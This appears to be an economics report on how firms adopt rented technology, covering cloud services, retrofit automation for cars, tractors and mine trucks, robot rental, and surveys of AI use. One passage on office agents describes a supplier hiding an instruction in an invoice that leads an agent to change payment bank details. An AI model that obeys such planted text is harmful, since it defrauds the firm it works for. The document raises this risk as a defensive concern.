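Firms that pay for the cloud use it for more than they used to. Between 2014 and 2025, the share of EU cloud users that rented office software rose from 34% to 72%. The share renting accounting and finance software rose from 31% to 58%, and the share renting computing power rose from 17% to 28%. But many firms still run their most important programs themselves. About 16% of all EU firms rent enterprise resource planning (ERP) software, which links a company's accounts, stock and orders in one system. Politis' *Cyprus Close to EU Average in E-Business App Use* reports that 41% of small EU firms and 89% of large ones use ERP software. Fewer than four in ten ERP users can therefore be renting it.

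A German survey measures depth more directly. The industry association Bitkom found that 90% of companies used cloud services in 2025, but only 47% of their IT applications ran in the cloud. *The Cloud Maturity Level That Small and Medium-Sized Enterprises Claim to Have* (Langer, 2026) discusses these results and argues that a subscription to Microsoft's office software and a planned move of a company's systems both count as using the cloud. Even in the 47% figure, a holiday calendar and a production system each count as one application.

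Metered billing offers a better measure, because a customer's bill rises with every hour of computing. Kannan, LaRiviere and McAfee, in *Characterizing the Usage Intensity of Public Cloud*, had access to Microsoft's monthly revenue from Azure, its cloud computing service, in 98 countries from July 2014 to July 2017. They started with 111 characteristics of each country and used a statistical method that keeps only those that help predict results in countries the model has not yet seen. It kept eight:

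- the size of the economy
- the supply of scientists and engineers
- auditing standards
- managers' willingness to delegate
- the quality of local suppliers
- secondary school enrolment
- fixed telephone lines
- fixed broadband subscriptions

Together these factors explained about half of revenue growth in the median country. Total GDP was by far the strongest predictor, but this is weak evidence about depth of adoption, since a country with twice as many firms will buy more computing. The skills measures are more informative. Kannan and colleagues were somewhat surprised at how much skills mattered, even after allowing for income and infrastructure.

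Azure customers everywhere could choose from the same data centres at the same prices. Only ten countries in the sample had an Azure data centre, yet almost every country had customers, and neither the number of local centres nor the price improved predictions of a country's use. The payment terms therefore can't explain why some countries used the service much more than others, though the same price is harder to afford where wages are low. Eurostat found a similar spread within the EU's single market, where 79% of Finnish firms and 18% of Bulgarian firms paid for cloud services in 2025.

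Two of the study's three researchers worked at Microsoft, which supplied the data and kept the actual revenue figures secret. Rich countries tend to have more engineers and better broadband, so Kannan and colleagues warn that their correlations can't show which factor causes the growth.

### Why firms took years to move

In 2014 Eurostat asked non-users of cloud computing what was stopping them. The most common answer, from 42%, was that they didn't know enough about it, and 37% named the risk of a security breach. Statistics Finland's *One-half of enterprises use cloud services* (2014) also found that a lack of information and expertise was the main obstacle. These answers may overstate the lack of knowledge, since a manager who sees no use for the cloud may find it easier to say they don't know enough about it.

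Firms that should know the most about cloud services adopted them earlier. In 2014, 45% of firms in information and communication already paid for cloud services, a share that EU firms as a whole didn't reach until 2023. Non-users in that sector, and in professional and scientific services, were less likely to cite a lack of knowledge. They most often cited security, followed by uncertainty about the law and about where the provider would keep their data. Existing cloud users also named security as the main reason for not using the cloud more. Better knowledge therefore removed one obstacle but made firms more aware of security risks.

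Existing equipment explains only part of the delay in cloud adoption. A firm that bought a server in 2013 had little reason to rent one in 2014. But if servers last about five years, that firm had at least two chances to switch by 2025, when nearly half of EU firms still paid for no cloud services.

The software and data on the server last much longer than the machine. Suppose our plumbing-parts wholesaler wants to replace its old accounting program with a rented one. It has to:

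1. export ten years of invoices and match the old product codes to the new program's fields
2. rebuild the connection to the warehouse system
3. run both programs side by side for at least one month-end, to check that the totals agree
4. retrain the clerks

The wholesaler may also have bought a permanent licence, in which case keeping its current software costs only a yearly maintenance fee. To switch, it would have to ask its auditor and lawyer about the new provider's contract, including how to get its data out if it later leaves.

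E-mail is much easier to move. Messages have a standard format, few other programs depend on them, and staff need little retraining. This probably explains why firms rented e-mail first and accounting software a few years later, with ERP far behind. It also suggests that the 30-year curve combines two processes. One is a quick decision to rent something simple, which some firms never make because they see no need, and the other is a slow move of the systems a business depends on.

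AI tools could fall into either group. A chat assistant, like e-mail, needs no connection to other systems, while an agent that pays invoices needs access to the accounting system. Old systems might slow agents less than they slowed the cloud, because an agent can often work through the old program's screens without anyone moving the data. Agents that write software may also make migration cheaper.

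Firms can also stop paying for cloud services. In Cyprus the share of firms using paid cloud services fell from 52.9% to 51.4% between 2023 and 2025, as Thiopoulou reports, while the EU average rose by more than seven percentage points. The drop in Cyprus is small and could be survey error.

### What people expected

For the average European firm, the cautious forecasts of cloud adoption made in 2014 were closer to the truth than the optimistic ones. The cautious forecasts predicted an S-curve with a slow start, in which firms would first rent to cut costs and find new uses only after years of learning. Many commentators thought instead that the cloud had already become the standard. Dark Reading's *Cloud Services Adoption* described cloud services as no longer optional for any business and expressed surprise at Eurostat's finding that adoption had barely passed 50% even in Finland.

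The gap in cloud use between large and small companies almost doubled between 2014 and 2025, according to Eurostat, although the European Parliamentary Research Service noted in 2016 that some experts expected it to close. The gap may now narrow because cloud use among large firms has little room left to grow. In Latvia, the share of small firms paying for cloud services rose by 5.8 percentage points in 2026, compared with 3.9 points for large firms, according to the Central Statistical Bureau of Latvia's *Uzņēmumos pieaug mākslīgā intelekta izmantošana* (2026).

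Forecasts of spending, by contrast, were too low. Kannan and colleagues fitted a logistic curve to 14 quarters of Amazon's cloud revenue, which began at about $1 billion a quarter in 2014. The curve levelled off at $24 billion to $31 billion a year. An industry forecast they cite implied about $30 billion for Amazon in 2020. Amazon reported about $45 billion for 2020 and $108 billion for 2024.

Kannan and colleagues also tried a curve with no ceiling, in which growth slows steadily as the service gets older. Both curves fitted the data, and they said they couldn't tell which was more likely to be right. The curve without a ceiling, extended to the end of 2024, gives roughly $30 billion a quarter, close to the $29 billion Amazon reported. Three and a half years of accurate figures were not enough to show whether the market would soon level off or grow sevenfold.

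Amazon's quarterly cloud revenue grew more than 25-fold between early 2014 and late 2024, while the share of EU firms paying for any cloud service roughly tripled. The two figures cover different places and customers, but the gap is too large to come from new users alone, so existing users must be spending far more each. Some of them are software companies that run their whole business on rented servers. Total spending on a metered service can therefore grow very fast while the typical firm rents little more than e-mail and office software.

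## Case reports of automation fitted to existing machines

A firm that moved to cloud software usually had to give up the program it was using, whereas a driver, farmer or mine that buys a retrofit keeps the machine and adds automation to it. If no retrofit is suitable, the customer may be able to rent a new robot.

### Driver assistance for cars already on the road

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, brakes and changes lanes while the driver watches the road. Tesla sends it wirelessly to cars that already have the cameras and computer it needs. US customers could once buy it outright, for as much as $15,000. Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla FSD ‘subscriptions’ hit 1.74M, counted the way Musk’s pay package wants* that Tesla ended those sales on 14 February 2026. New customers can only subscribe, for $99 a month. At that rate, a subscriber would take more than twelve years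 to spend $15,000.

| Quarter | Active FSD subscriptions (millions) | Teslas ever delivered (millions) | Subscriptions as a share of deliveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | 0.85 | 7.6 | 11% |
| Q3 2025 | 1.04 | 8.5 | 12% |
| Q1 2026 | 1.28 | 9.2 | 14% |
| Q2 2026 | 1.48 | 9.7 | 15% |
| Q3 2026 | 1.74 | 10.2 | 17% |

These are Tesla's own figures. The first row comes from Tesla (2026), the next three from Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026), and the last from Lambert. The count includes people who paid once, even years ago, and leaves out free trials. It follows the definition in chief executive Elon Musk's 2025 pay package, which sets 10 million active subscriptions as a milestone.

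Tesla counted 1.1 million FSD "subscribers" at the end of 2025, but 70% of them had bought the software outright, according to Electrek's *Tesla discloses ‘FSD subscriber’ count for the first time*. Only about 330,000 were paying monthly. Stumpf reports in *Tesla Says 75% Of New Car Buyers Subscribe To FSD* that monthly payers made up more than half of the total by October 2026, so there were at least 870,000 of them.

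Tesla's monthly subscribers more than doubled in nine months. The lower upfront cost may explain some of this, but Tesla had also stopped offering the option to pay upfront, was giving a free month with every new car, and was winning approval in more countries. It has not published how many subscribers cancel.

The 17% in the table understates use among cars that could run FSD because it is a share of all Teslas ever delivered, including scrapped cars, cars with unsuitable computers and cars in countries that have not approved the software. Tesla doesn't publish the number of eligible cars. If half of all Teslas delivered were eligible, the share would be 34%.

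FSD needs no new hardware in an eligible car, but new cars could account for all of its recent growth. Between April 2025 and September 2026, Tesla delivered 2.6 million vehicles, while FSD's subscription count rose by 0.9 million. In North America, more than 75% of new deliveries in the third quarter of 2026 included FSD, up from 55% the quarter before. Lambert points out that Tesla doesn't define this figure. Even so, many drivers seem to start using FSD when they change cars, which ties its spread to how often cars are replaced.

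Europe offers better evidence that owners will add the software to a car they already have. By the end of September 2026, nine EU countries had approved FSD, and Tesla counted more than 100,000 users there, according to 苏 (2026), in *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华”*. Some of these users may have been on free trials. Many of the cars were probably already on the road before approval, because most of these countries are small and drivers there are unlikely to have bought 100,000 new Teslas in the few months since the first approval. Adoption in these countries could start only after safety approval.

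### When the old computer is too slow

About 4 million Teslas built between roughly 2019 and 2023, nearly two in five of all the cars the company has delivered, have an older onboard computer called Hardware 3. From 2016, Tesla told buyers that every car it was making had the hardware for full self-driving, according to Electrek (2026). In April 2026 Musk admitted that with their existing computers and cameras, millions of Teslas could not drive without human supervision, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Offers Amends for Teslas Lacking the Ability to Self-Drive* (2026).

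Hardware 3's weak point is memory bandwidth, the speed at which the chip can read data from memory. A driving model must reread its parameters for each new set of camera images. At a shareholder meeting on 3 December 2026, Musk said that Hardware 3 had only about an eighth of its successor's effective bandwidth, instead of the roughly one third it was designed to have. He blamed a component from another company. On that basis, IT之家's *影响全球约400万辆特斯拉汽车，马斯克承认HW3硬件有缺陷* (2026) puts Hardware 3's bandwidth at about 28 gigabytes a second, compared with the 68 that Tesla published in 2019.

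At the published 68 gigabytes a second, the computer could run a 2-gigabyte model 34 times a second, but only 14 times at 28 gigabytes a second. A car moving at 30 metres a second on a motorway would then travel about 2 metres between runs, instead of less than 1. Engineers can respond with a smaller model, as Tesla has done. In 2026 it began sending owners of these cars FSD v14 lite, a reduced version that imitates the full version's driving, starting in the United States and South Korea.

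The reduced version still needs a supervising driver. Tesla expects to offer unsupervised driving in customers' cars from about the second quarter of 2027, and only on its newest hardware. Owners of older cars have asked whether they will get a new computer free, but the company skipped the question in October 2026 (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call*). In July it had no plan to refit those cars, and the chip that might make a refit possible was not yet in production. Electrek also reported that Tesla's humanoid robot would get that chip first. Owners have brought class actions in the United States, China and Australia.

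In December Musk raised the possibility of a discount on a new car for people who had bought FSD, according to WinFuture's *Tesla* (2026). The retrofit will have failed for owners who accept, and they will be buying a new car instead.

FSD runs on the car's own computer because the car cannot wait for an answer over a mobile connection. Robots and other machines that must react at once are also limited by their onboard computers. Office AI mostly avoids this limit because it runs in the provider's data centre.

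Liability also limits what a supervised system is worth. The driver still has to watch the road, so a delivery company that subscribes saves no wages. George reports in *Tesla Says It Has 1.1 Million Full Self-Driving Subscribers* that FSD had also faced several safety investigations and lawsuits by January 2026. Removing the supervising driver would save far more money, but someone else would then be liable for crashes.

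### Steering kits for tractors

A satellite guidance kit for a tractor has a receiver, a display and either a motor that turns the steering wheel or a valve that steers through the hydraulics. The driver stays in the cab and usually takes over at the end of each row. The gain comes from straight, evenly spaced passes. If a driver with a 40-foot sprayer overlaps the previous pass by two feet to avoid missing a strip, exact steering saves about 5% of the passes, fuel and spray.

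Farmers can buy satellite guidance as part of a new machine or separately, to fit to equipment they already own. *Most Row Crop Acreage Managed Using Auto-steer and Guidance Systems* (McFadden and Njuki, 2023) attributes the appeal of guidance to its low price and to how easy it is to install, calibrate and use. The satellites were free to use, and the US government stopped deliberately degrading the civilian signal in 2000.

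The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) has surveyed farmers about guidance systems for more than twenty years, covering a few crops at a time. Farmers used these systems on 5.3% of the land planted with corn in 2001 and 58.4% in 2016, according to the USDA Economic Research Service's *Most row crop acreage is now managed using auto-steer and guidance systems*. The share was 55.9% for winter wheat in 2017, 54.5% for soybeans in 2018 and 64.5% for cotton in 2019. The service estimates that it was 72.9% for sorghum in 2019.

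The corn figures allow the same calculation as the cloud figures. With a ceiling of 100%, ln(*P* / (*c* − *P*)) was −2.88 in 2001 and 0.34 in 2016:

*b* = (0.34 + 2.88) / 15 ≈ 0.215

The climb from 10% to 90% then takes about 20 years, from 2004 to 2025, compared with about 30 years for cloud services in EU firms. By the same calculation, the tractor's own share of American farm horsepower took about 32 years to make that climb. Horsepower and acres are roughly comparable measures because both give large farms more weight.

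The ceiling on adoption is probably below 100%. The fitted curve implies that farmers used guidance on 86% of corn land in 2023, but only 52% of midsize crop farms and 70% of large ones used it that year, according to the USDA Economic Research Service's *Precision agriculture use increases with farm size and varies widely by technology*. Counting farms gives a lower figure than counting acres, as it did for tractors, but 70% of large farms is still hard to reconcile with 86% of the land. Lowering the ceiling to 80% shortens the estimated climb to about 18 years.

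Retrofit kits probably sped this up, but the USDA series doesn't separate them from factory-fitted systems. On the fitted curve, the share never rose by more than 5.4 percentage points a year. If farmers had replaced a tenth of their tractors each year, new machines with built-in guidance could have produced that growth without any kits. If they had replaced only a twentieth, new machines could have added at most 5 points a year, and kits would have had to supply some of the growth when it was fastest. The lower replacement rate is more likely because tractors often work for twenty years or more.

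Factors other than retrofitting probably also affected how fast guidance spread. Variable-rate technology, which changes the amount of seed or fertiliser from one part of a field to another, can also be added to existing equipment. *Setting the Record Straight on Precision Agriculture Adoption* (Purdue University, 2019) reports that many farmers tried it before guidance, yet its use rarely exceeds 20% of farms, while guidance and related automatic controls spread as fast as any major farm technology in history. Purdue University (2021) reports that guidance in some cases spread as fast as genetically modified seed, even though seed needs no new machine.

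One explanation is that variable-rate equipment leaves more work to the farmer. A guided tractor holds its line as soon as the driver switches the system on, but variable-rate equipment needs someone to map the soil and decide how much fertiliser each patch should get. Griffin, an agricultural economist at Kansas State University, says of guidance that "the user is endowed with the ability to use it". K-State (2023) reports that American farmers use data tools such as yield and soil maps on less than a quarter of planted land. The other explanation is that variable-rate equipment doesn't pay well enough. Purdue's analysts think farmers like the idea but aren't convinced of its value. Both explanations may be true, because the work of making the maps reduces the return.

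Guidance raises farm profits only slightly. Studies summarised by Purdue University found that satellite mapping, guidance or variable-rate tools raised operating profit by 1.1% to 2.8% for corn and 1.1% to 1.8% for soybeans. If a corn farm earns $100 an acre and a kit costs $10,000, the kit would pay for itself in roughly four to nine years on 1,000 acres and in less than two years on 5,000 acres. Larger farms therefore have more reason to adopt guidance, as they did with the reaper, and they are more likely to do so. Of the largest fifth of corn farms, 73% used guidance in 2016, according to *Largest Farms Most Likely To Adopt Precision Agriculture Guidance Systems* (2023).

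Because the driver stayed in the cab, guidance needed no new safety approval and did not change who was responsible. Farm size became the main limit on adoption instead.

### Kits that take over from the driver

By spring 2025, the trade magazine *Precision Agriculture Digital Digest* (2025) had run the headline "Become autonomous without a new vehicle". Companies had spent a decade trying to sell kits that automate existing road vehicles, and several had given up.

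In 2014 Cruise, which later became a robotaxi company, offered a $10,000 kit that would drive certain Audi models on motorways, but it dropped the product. In 2016 the start-up comma.ai cancelled a $999 driver-assistance kit soon after the US road safety regulator asked it to show that the kit was safe. The company later returned with a device at a similar price that works with several hundred car models and still requires an attentive driver. All of those models have factory-fitted steering and brakes that a computer can control. The device cannot control older cars that lack these systems, so its market depends on the age of the cars already on the road.

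The business case is stronger for lorries, because the driver's wage is a large part of the cost of a journey. Otto started in 2016 with a plan to fit self-driving kits to existing lorries. Uber bought it within months and closed its lorry programme in 2018. Starsky Robotics, which also converted ordinary lorries, sent one down a Florida highway with nobody aboard in 2019 and shut down the following year.

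Another company, Kodiak, has started in a narrower market. Atlas Energy Solutions, which hauls sand to oil wells in west Texas, owns its lorries and pays Kodiak a recurring fee for the system that drives them. Atlas ordered 100 systems, and the first driverless lorries began deliveries around the start of 2025 on private roads between the sand plant and the wells, where traffic is light and public road rules matter less.

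Driverless operation on public motorways requires more of the vehicle. Aurora began driverless deliveries between Dallas and Houston in spring 2025. Within weeks it put an observer back in the driver's seat. Paccar, which makes the lorries, had requested this because the lorries contained prototype parts. A lorry without a driver needs backup steering and brakes in case the main ones fail, and most lorries on the road don't have them. An operator with a ten-year-old fleet may therefore have to wait for new vehicles, even if the driving software is sold by monthly subscription.

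Mines have gone furthest in fitting automation to existing machines. Komatsu has supplied driverless haul trucks commercially since 2008, but mines can also convert the trucks they already have. The Roy Hill iron ore mine in Western Australia set out to convert all 96 of its trucks, which came from two makers. Quarries are now following, and in 2025 the building materials company Heidelberg Materials announced a plan to put a camera-based system from the start-up Pronto on more than 100 trucks over three years. Pronto started in 2018 with a $5,000 driver-assistance kit for road lorries and later turned to quarries and mines.

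Construction is at an earlier stage than mining. Bedrock Robotics, founded by former Waymo engineers, launched publicly in July 2025 with $80 million in funding and a retrofit kit for excavators. It aimed to have machines working without an operator in 2026, but that target is weaker evidence than the operating hours recorded at mines.

Mines came first because retrofits could save them more labor per machine. A haul truck that runs all 168 hours of the week needs just over four drivers on 40-hour weeks. If each costs $100,000 a year, a kit that replaces them saves more than $400,000 a year per truck. A kit on an excavator that works a 40-hour week saves at most one operator's pay.

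The cost of preparing the site differs even more. Suppose that mapping a site, fencing it off and satisfying the safety inspector costs $200,000. A mine with 50 trucks and 20 years of ore spreads that over 1,000 machine-years, or $200 each. A building contractor with three excavators on a four-month job spreads it over only one machine-year. Even if the kit were free, the contractor would lose money unless the supplier could make the preparation much cheaper or reuse it on the next job. For these machines, site preparation and safety approval have largely replaced the price of the equipment as the obstacle.

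### Robots rented by the month or the task

Some jobs have no existing machine to convert. A small factory where workers load a press by hand needs a robot arm, which it can rent. In 2021, the rental firm Formic supplied one to Polar Manufacturing, a Chicago company that makes metal hinges, for the equivalent of $8 an hour, when the minimum wage there was about $15. Formic also installed and maintained the arm. Polar moved the worker who had done the job to another task.

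Renting is still a small part of the market. In its 2025 release on service robots, the International Federation of Robotics counted a rental fleet of more than 24,500 professional machines in 2024, 31% more than the year before. The fleet therefore grew by about 5,800 robots, equal to about 3% of the almost 200,000 professional service robots that manufacturers sold that year. If the upfront price were the main obstacle, more customers would presumably rent. They may also dislike long contracts, or find the rent too high for how much they would use the robot.

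A customer can spend more on supporting a rented robot than on the rent. In September 2023 the New York police began testing a wheeled security robot, the Knightscope K5, in the Times Square subway station. The city rented it for about $9 an hour, but officers had to accompany it, which cost several times as much. It also could not use the stairs. The police ended the trial within five months. The city lost little because it had rented the robot, but counts of rented robots include short trials like this one.

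Some suppliers charge for each finished task, such as each item a warehouse robot helps to pick. The supplier then loses money when the robot breaks down or stands idle, so it will want customers with steady work and simple buildings and has a reason to refuse others. Adoption is then limited by the supplier's willingness to take on difficult sites and its number of technicians, rather than by the buyer's capital. If one technician can set up two warehouses a month, a company with 30 technicians can set up only 720 a year, however many customers sign up.

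### Agents that operate old software through its screens

Offices have for years used robotic process automation (RPA) to retrofit old software. An RPA script clicks buttons, copies figures and fills in forms on a program's screens as a clerk would, so the old program needs no changes. UiPath, Automation Anywhere and Blue Prism built large businesses on RPA.

But the scripts break easily. A script finds the "Approve" button by its label or its place on the page, and fails when an update moves or renames it. If a script uses three programs, each program gets four updates a year, and one update in ten breaks the script, it needs 1.2 repairs a year, and a firm with 200 such scripts needs 240. Few firms reached that scale. In Deloitte's 2018 survey of the technology, only 3% of organisations had expanded to 50 or more software robots. The consultancy EY had earlier put the failure rate of first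 projects at 30% to 50%. Both firms sold advice on the subject, so they had an interest in describing it as difficult but also as worth doing.

An AI agent takes a screenshot, chooses what to click, and takes another screenshot, so it can usually find an "Approve" button that has moved. On OSWorld, a test of 369 tasks in ordinary desktop programs, the best model in spring 2024 completed 12%, while people completed about 72%. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that its GPT-5.4 model completed 75% on a corrected version of the test. That figure comes from the model's supplier, and the short test tasks are easier than closing a company's books at the end of the month.

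AI products have also been withdrawn quickly. In January 2025, OpenAI launched Operator, an agent that used a web browser, for customers who paid $200 a month. It closed Operator as a separate product that August, after moving its abilities into ChatGPT. A firm that had written instructions and trained staff around Operator had to adapt both, which added to its maintenance costs.

Agents tend to be cheaper than scripts for low-volume tasks, because an agent's cost grows with use while a script's cost is mostly writing and repair. If entering an invoice takes an agent 30 steps at one cent each, the plumbing-parts wholesaler would pay 30 cents per invoice, or $14,400 a year for 4,000 invoices a month. A script costs almost nothing to run, and if each repair takes eight hours at $100 an hour, its 1.2 repairs a year would cost $960, plus the cost of writing it. But for a task that comes up 100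 times a month, the agent would cost $360 a year and the script would still cost $960. Firms have many of these low-volume tasks, and most were never worth a script. Agents can also write and repair the scripts for high-volume tasks, which lowers the cost of those too.

Errors matter more for agents than for scripts. A script normally stops when it reaches an unfamiliar screen. An auditor can also test it once and expect the same result next time. An agent may carry on and do something plausible but wrong. If it gets each step right 99% of the time and never detects its mistakes, it completes 74% of 30-step tasks correctly. At 99.9% it completes 97%, which would still leave the wholesaler with about 120 wrong invoices a month. Finding them could take a clerk much of the time that the agent had saved.

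The other obstacle is permission, because the agent needs a login to work through the screens, and the login gives it most of the powers of the person whose job it is doing. The agent also reads whatever appears on the screen, including text that outsiders wrote. A supplier could hide an instruction in an invoice telling the agent to change the bank details for payment, and agents sometimes follow such instructions. A cautious wholesaler would therefore let the agent prepare payments and have a clerk release them. This reduces the risk, but the clerk's time then limits how much the agent can do.

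## Surveys of AI use in firms

When a wholesaler uses an AI agent to operate its old programs, its finance chief knows how the company pays for the agent. In *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed 734 American finance executives near the end of 2025. They drew mainly on a regular survey that Duke University runs with the Federal Reserve Banks of Richmond and Atlanta.

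### What firms spend

| | Firms with under 500 employees | Firms with 500 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Share of AI spending on subscriptions, services and training | 65% | 54% |
| Median planned AI spending, 2026 | $12,500 | $300,000 |
| Median planned AI spending per employee, 2026 | $357 | $258 |

The small firms' $357 per employee is about $30 a month, or 0.6% of a $60,000 salary. Most small firms planned to spend $20,000 or less, while about 30% of large ones planned to spend over $1 million. Large firms put more of their money into hardware and software they develop themselves.

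Large firms can usually borrow cheaply, so they are unlikely to rent mainly because they lack capital. A simpler reason is that the suppliers of the strongest models don't sell copies of them. The 65% and 54% also include training, a complementary investment, so fees alone make up a smaller share.

### How much capital users add

Baslandze and colleagues also asked how much AI had changed, or would change, each firm's revenue, employment and assets. They split the resulting gain in revenue per worker into two parts:

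growth in revenue per worker = *α* × growth in capital per worker + residual

The first part is capital deepening, or more equipment and software per worker. The parameter *α* measures how strongly output responds to capital, and is set at 0.4 for manufacturing and construction, 0.2 for low-skill services and 0.3 for all other sectors. When *α* is 0.3, 10% more capital per worker raises revenue per worker by about 3%. The residual covers everything else, such as better products, faster work or higher prices.

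A rough version of the calculation uses the firms' average answers for 2026 and sets *α* at 0.3. Large firms expected AI to raise revenue by 1.83% and the value of their property and equipment by 1.13%, and to cut employment by 0.70%. Revenue per worker would then rise by 2.53% and capital per worker by 1.83%. Capital deepening contributes 0.3 × 1.83 = 0.55 percentage points, or 22% of the gain in revenue per worker, and more than a third of that contribution comes from having fewer workers. Small firms expected AI to raise revenue by 1.82%, property and equipment by 0.70% and employment by 0.08%, so capital deepening contributes 11% of their gain. The full calculation, which uses each sector's *α* and includes intangible assets, gives an average of about 15%.

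In the 1990s, by contrast, American firms bought their own computers and software, and capital deepening and the residual contributed roughly equally to productivity growth. But the 1990s figures cover the whole economy, while the 15% is for a typical user of AI. Including investment by the few technology companies building the data centres that everyone else rents would make the contrast smaller.

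Accounting also explains part of the low figure. If a firm pays $10,000 for a subscription and earns $15,000 more revenue, all $15,000 goes into the residual, although two thirds of it pays for the use of the provider's software and machines. Baslandze and colleagues got similar results when they treated part of the AI spending as capital, so the accounting probably doesn't explain most of the gap.

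The survey answers are rough. Executives chose from ranges such as "1 to 5%", which the researchers converted to the midpoint, 3%. An average revenue gain of 1.83% could therefore mean that 61% of firms chose that range and the rest reported no change. It's also hard to know how much of a year's sales growth came from AI.

Baslandze and colleagues conclude that access by subscription "may speed diffusion". They can't test this with their survey, because it has no comparison group of firms that had to buy their AI outright.

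### How many firms use AI

Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau sends 200,000 businesses a short questionnaire that includes a question on whether they used AI in the past two weeks. From November 2025 to February 2026, it added more detailed questions about AI. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) report in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* that 18% of firms used AI in at least one business function between November and January. Weighted by employment, the share was 32%.

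An employment-weighted adoption rate counts every employee of a firm that uses AI, including those who don't use it themselves. Suppose nine firms have 10 employees each, a tenth has 110, and only the tenth uses AI. The share of firms using AI is 10%, but the employment-weighted share is 55%, even if only three of the 110 employees use it.

Until autumn 2025 the Census Bureau asked whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services". On 17 November it began asking whether a business used AI "in any of its business functions". Our plumbing-parts wholesaler, whose agent matches invoices, could reasonably have answered no to the old question and would answer yes to the new one. The share of businesses reporting AI use was about 10% in September and 17.3% in November, according to the think tank EIG. Under the old wording the share had taken a year to rise by 3.9 percentage points, so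 most of the jump in a chart that joins the two series comes from the change in wording. The effect differed between industries. Allen (2026) finds in a Federal Reserve note, *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, that the reported rate rose by 47% in professional services and by 159% in manufacturing, where much of the use is presumably in the office.

The Bureau changed the wording again on 19 October 2026. An executive order led it to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", and the question now gives different examples (Willison 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). This change seems to have mattered much less. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* gives the share as 24.6% in the last survey with the old name, then 24.2%, then 25.0% for the two weeks to 1 November.

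Large firms lead in AI use, as they did with cloud services. According to Willison's chart, an average of 40.7% of firms with 250 or more employees used AI in the six surveys up to early October 2026. The share was 21.1% for firms with five to nine employees and 23.3% for those with one to four. The smallest firms used AI more than the next group despite having fewer people who might use it, which fits the prediction that renting helps users too small to buy. But age could also explain the difference, since many of the smallest firms are young and young firms were more likely to use the cloud.

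Bonney and colleagues report that only about 10% of the businesses that received the detailed questions answered, which still produced about 117,000 responses. A large sample doesn't correct the bias that arises if AI users and non-users respond at different rates. If 20% of all firms used AI, and 12% of users but only 9.5% of non-users responded, the overall response rate would be 10%, but users would make up 24% of the responses. Another 10% to 11% of respondents said they didn't know whether their firm used AI. If all of those firms did, the 18% use rate would rise to nearly 29%.

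Other surveys from about the same time gave much higher figures. A survey by Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, summarised by Allen, found that 41% of American workers used generative AI at work in November 2025. A survey of executives that month found that firms using AI employed 78% of the workforce. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports that 69% of firms used AI, based on a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia.

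Allen thinks most of the gap between 18% and 78% comes from whom each survey represents. Firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 95% of American firms but employ only 27% of workers, so counting firms mostly means counting small ones. Executives may also feel pressure to say their company uses AI, while someone filling in a Census form may leave out an occasional chatbot query as trivial. Both figures measure how widespread AI use is, so neither is much help in judging how much work AI has changed.

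### How fast the share is rising

The surveys are more useful for measuring speed, because a steady bias affects the first and last figures alike. The table applies the logistic formula to each series, assuming that everyone eventually adopts AI. The British row uses a government survey reported in *Nearly half of real estate businesses now use AI, government survey finds* (Ingham, 2026).

| Series | Period | Start | End | *b* | Years from 10% to 90% |
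|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US firms, old Census question | September 2024 to September 2025 | 5.7% | 9.6% | 0.56 | 8 |
| US firms, new Census question | November 2025 to October 2026 | 17.3% | 24.6% | 0.50 | 9 |
| US workers using generative AI at work | November 2024 to November 2025 | 31.0% | 40.7% | 0.42 | 10 |
| British firms, government survey | early 2025 to early 2026 | 16% | 32% | 0.90 | 5 |
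| EU firms paying for cloud services | 2014 to 2025 | 18% | 53% | 0.15 | 30 |

The two Census questions give very different levels of AI use but nearly the same speed of adoption, which is some evidence that the speed is real. The British figure looks too fast. ONS, Britain's statistics office, found that the share of firms with ten or more employees using AI almost tripled between autumn 2023 and June 2026. That is just under 50% growth a year, while the government survey shows a doubling.

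AI therefore seems to be spreading through firms about three times as fast as cloud services did in Europe. Firms rent both, and both run on computers that firms already own, so the payment terms can't explain the difference. AI may be more useful, or easier to start using, since a chat assistant doesn't require a firm to move its data. The AI series are also much shorter, and a curve fitted to a single year could easily be wrong about the next eight. Adoption may level off well below 100%.

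The British survey also gives some evidence of how long firms take to start using AI. In 2025, only 5% of firms were planning to introduce AI, 29% had no current plans, and 51% said that AI wasn't relevant to them. A year later, the share using AI had risen by 16 percentage points. Even if every firm with a plan had carried it out, at least 11 of those points would have come from firms that had no plan a year earlier. A firm that needs to budget for new machines would usually have a plan. Some of these firms may have started without much of a decision, for example when a supplier added AI features to software they already rented. Others may have been using the same software all along and only begun to call it AI.

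### How much they use it

Most firms that use AI use it narrowly. The Census Bureau's detailed questions covered 15 business functions, and 57% of the firms using AI had it in three or fewer. The most common were sales and marketing (52% of firms using AI), strategy and business development (45%) and IT (41%). Among firms whose workers used generative AI, 65% limited it to three tasks or fewer, most often writing, searching for information and analysing documents.

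Some AI use starts without a decision by the firm. Workers used AI for their tasks in 23% of firms, while 18% of firms reported using it in a business function. An employee with a web browser can start without a budget, which was impossible with a lathe or a mainframe. This quickly raises the share of firms using AI, but it is unlikely to lead to an agent that pays invoices, because the employee can't give it access to the firm's accounts.

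More than two thirds of the executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey regularly used AI themselves, but use averaged 1.5 hours a week. Nine in ten said AI had made no difference to employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years. In the worker survey, 35% of American workers had used generative AI on the job in the past week, but only 12% had used it every day. In the Federal Reserve staff paper *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) likewise conclude that most firms use AI lightly or not at all.

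These figures are already dated. Most come from late 2025 or early 2026, before the latest agents, and the Census Bureau hasn't kept asking its detailed questions. Even so, the subscription price doesn't explain why an executive who already has the tool uses it for only 90 minutes a week.

### Whether cost holds firms back

The finance executives whose firms had not invested in AI in 2025 mainly gave four reasons, and small and large firms gave similar ones:

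- the technology was not yet mature
- their workforce lacked training
- they worried about privacy
- they were unsure what AI could do

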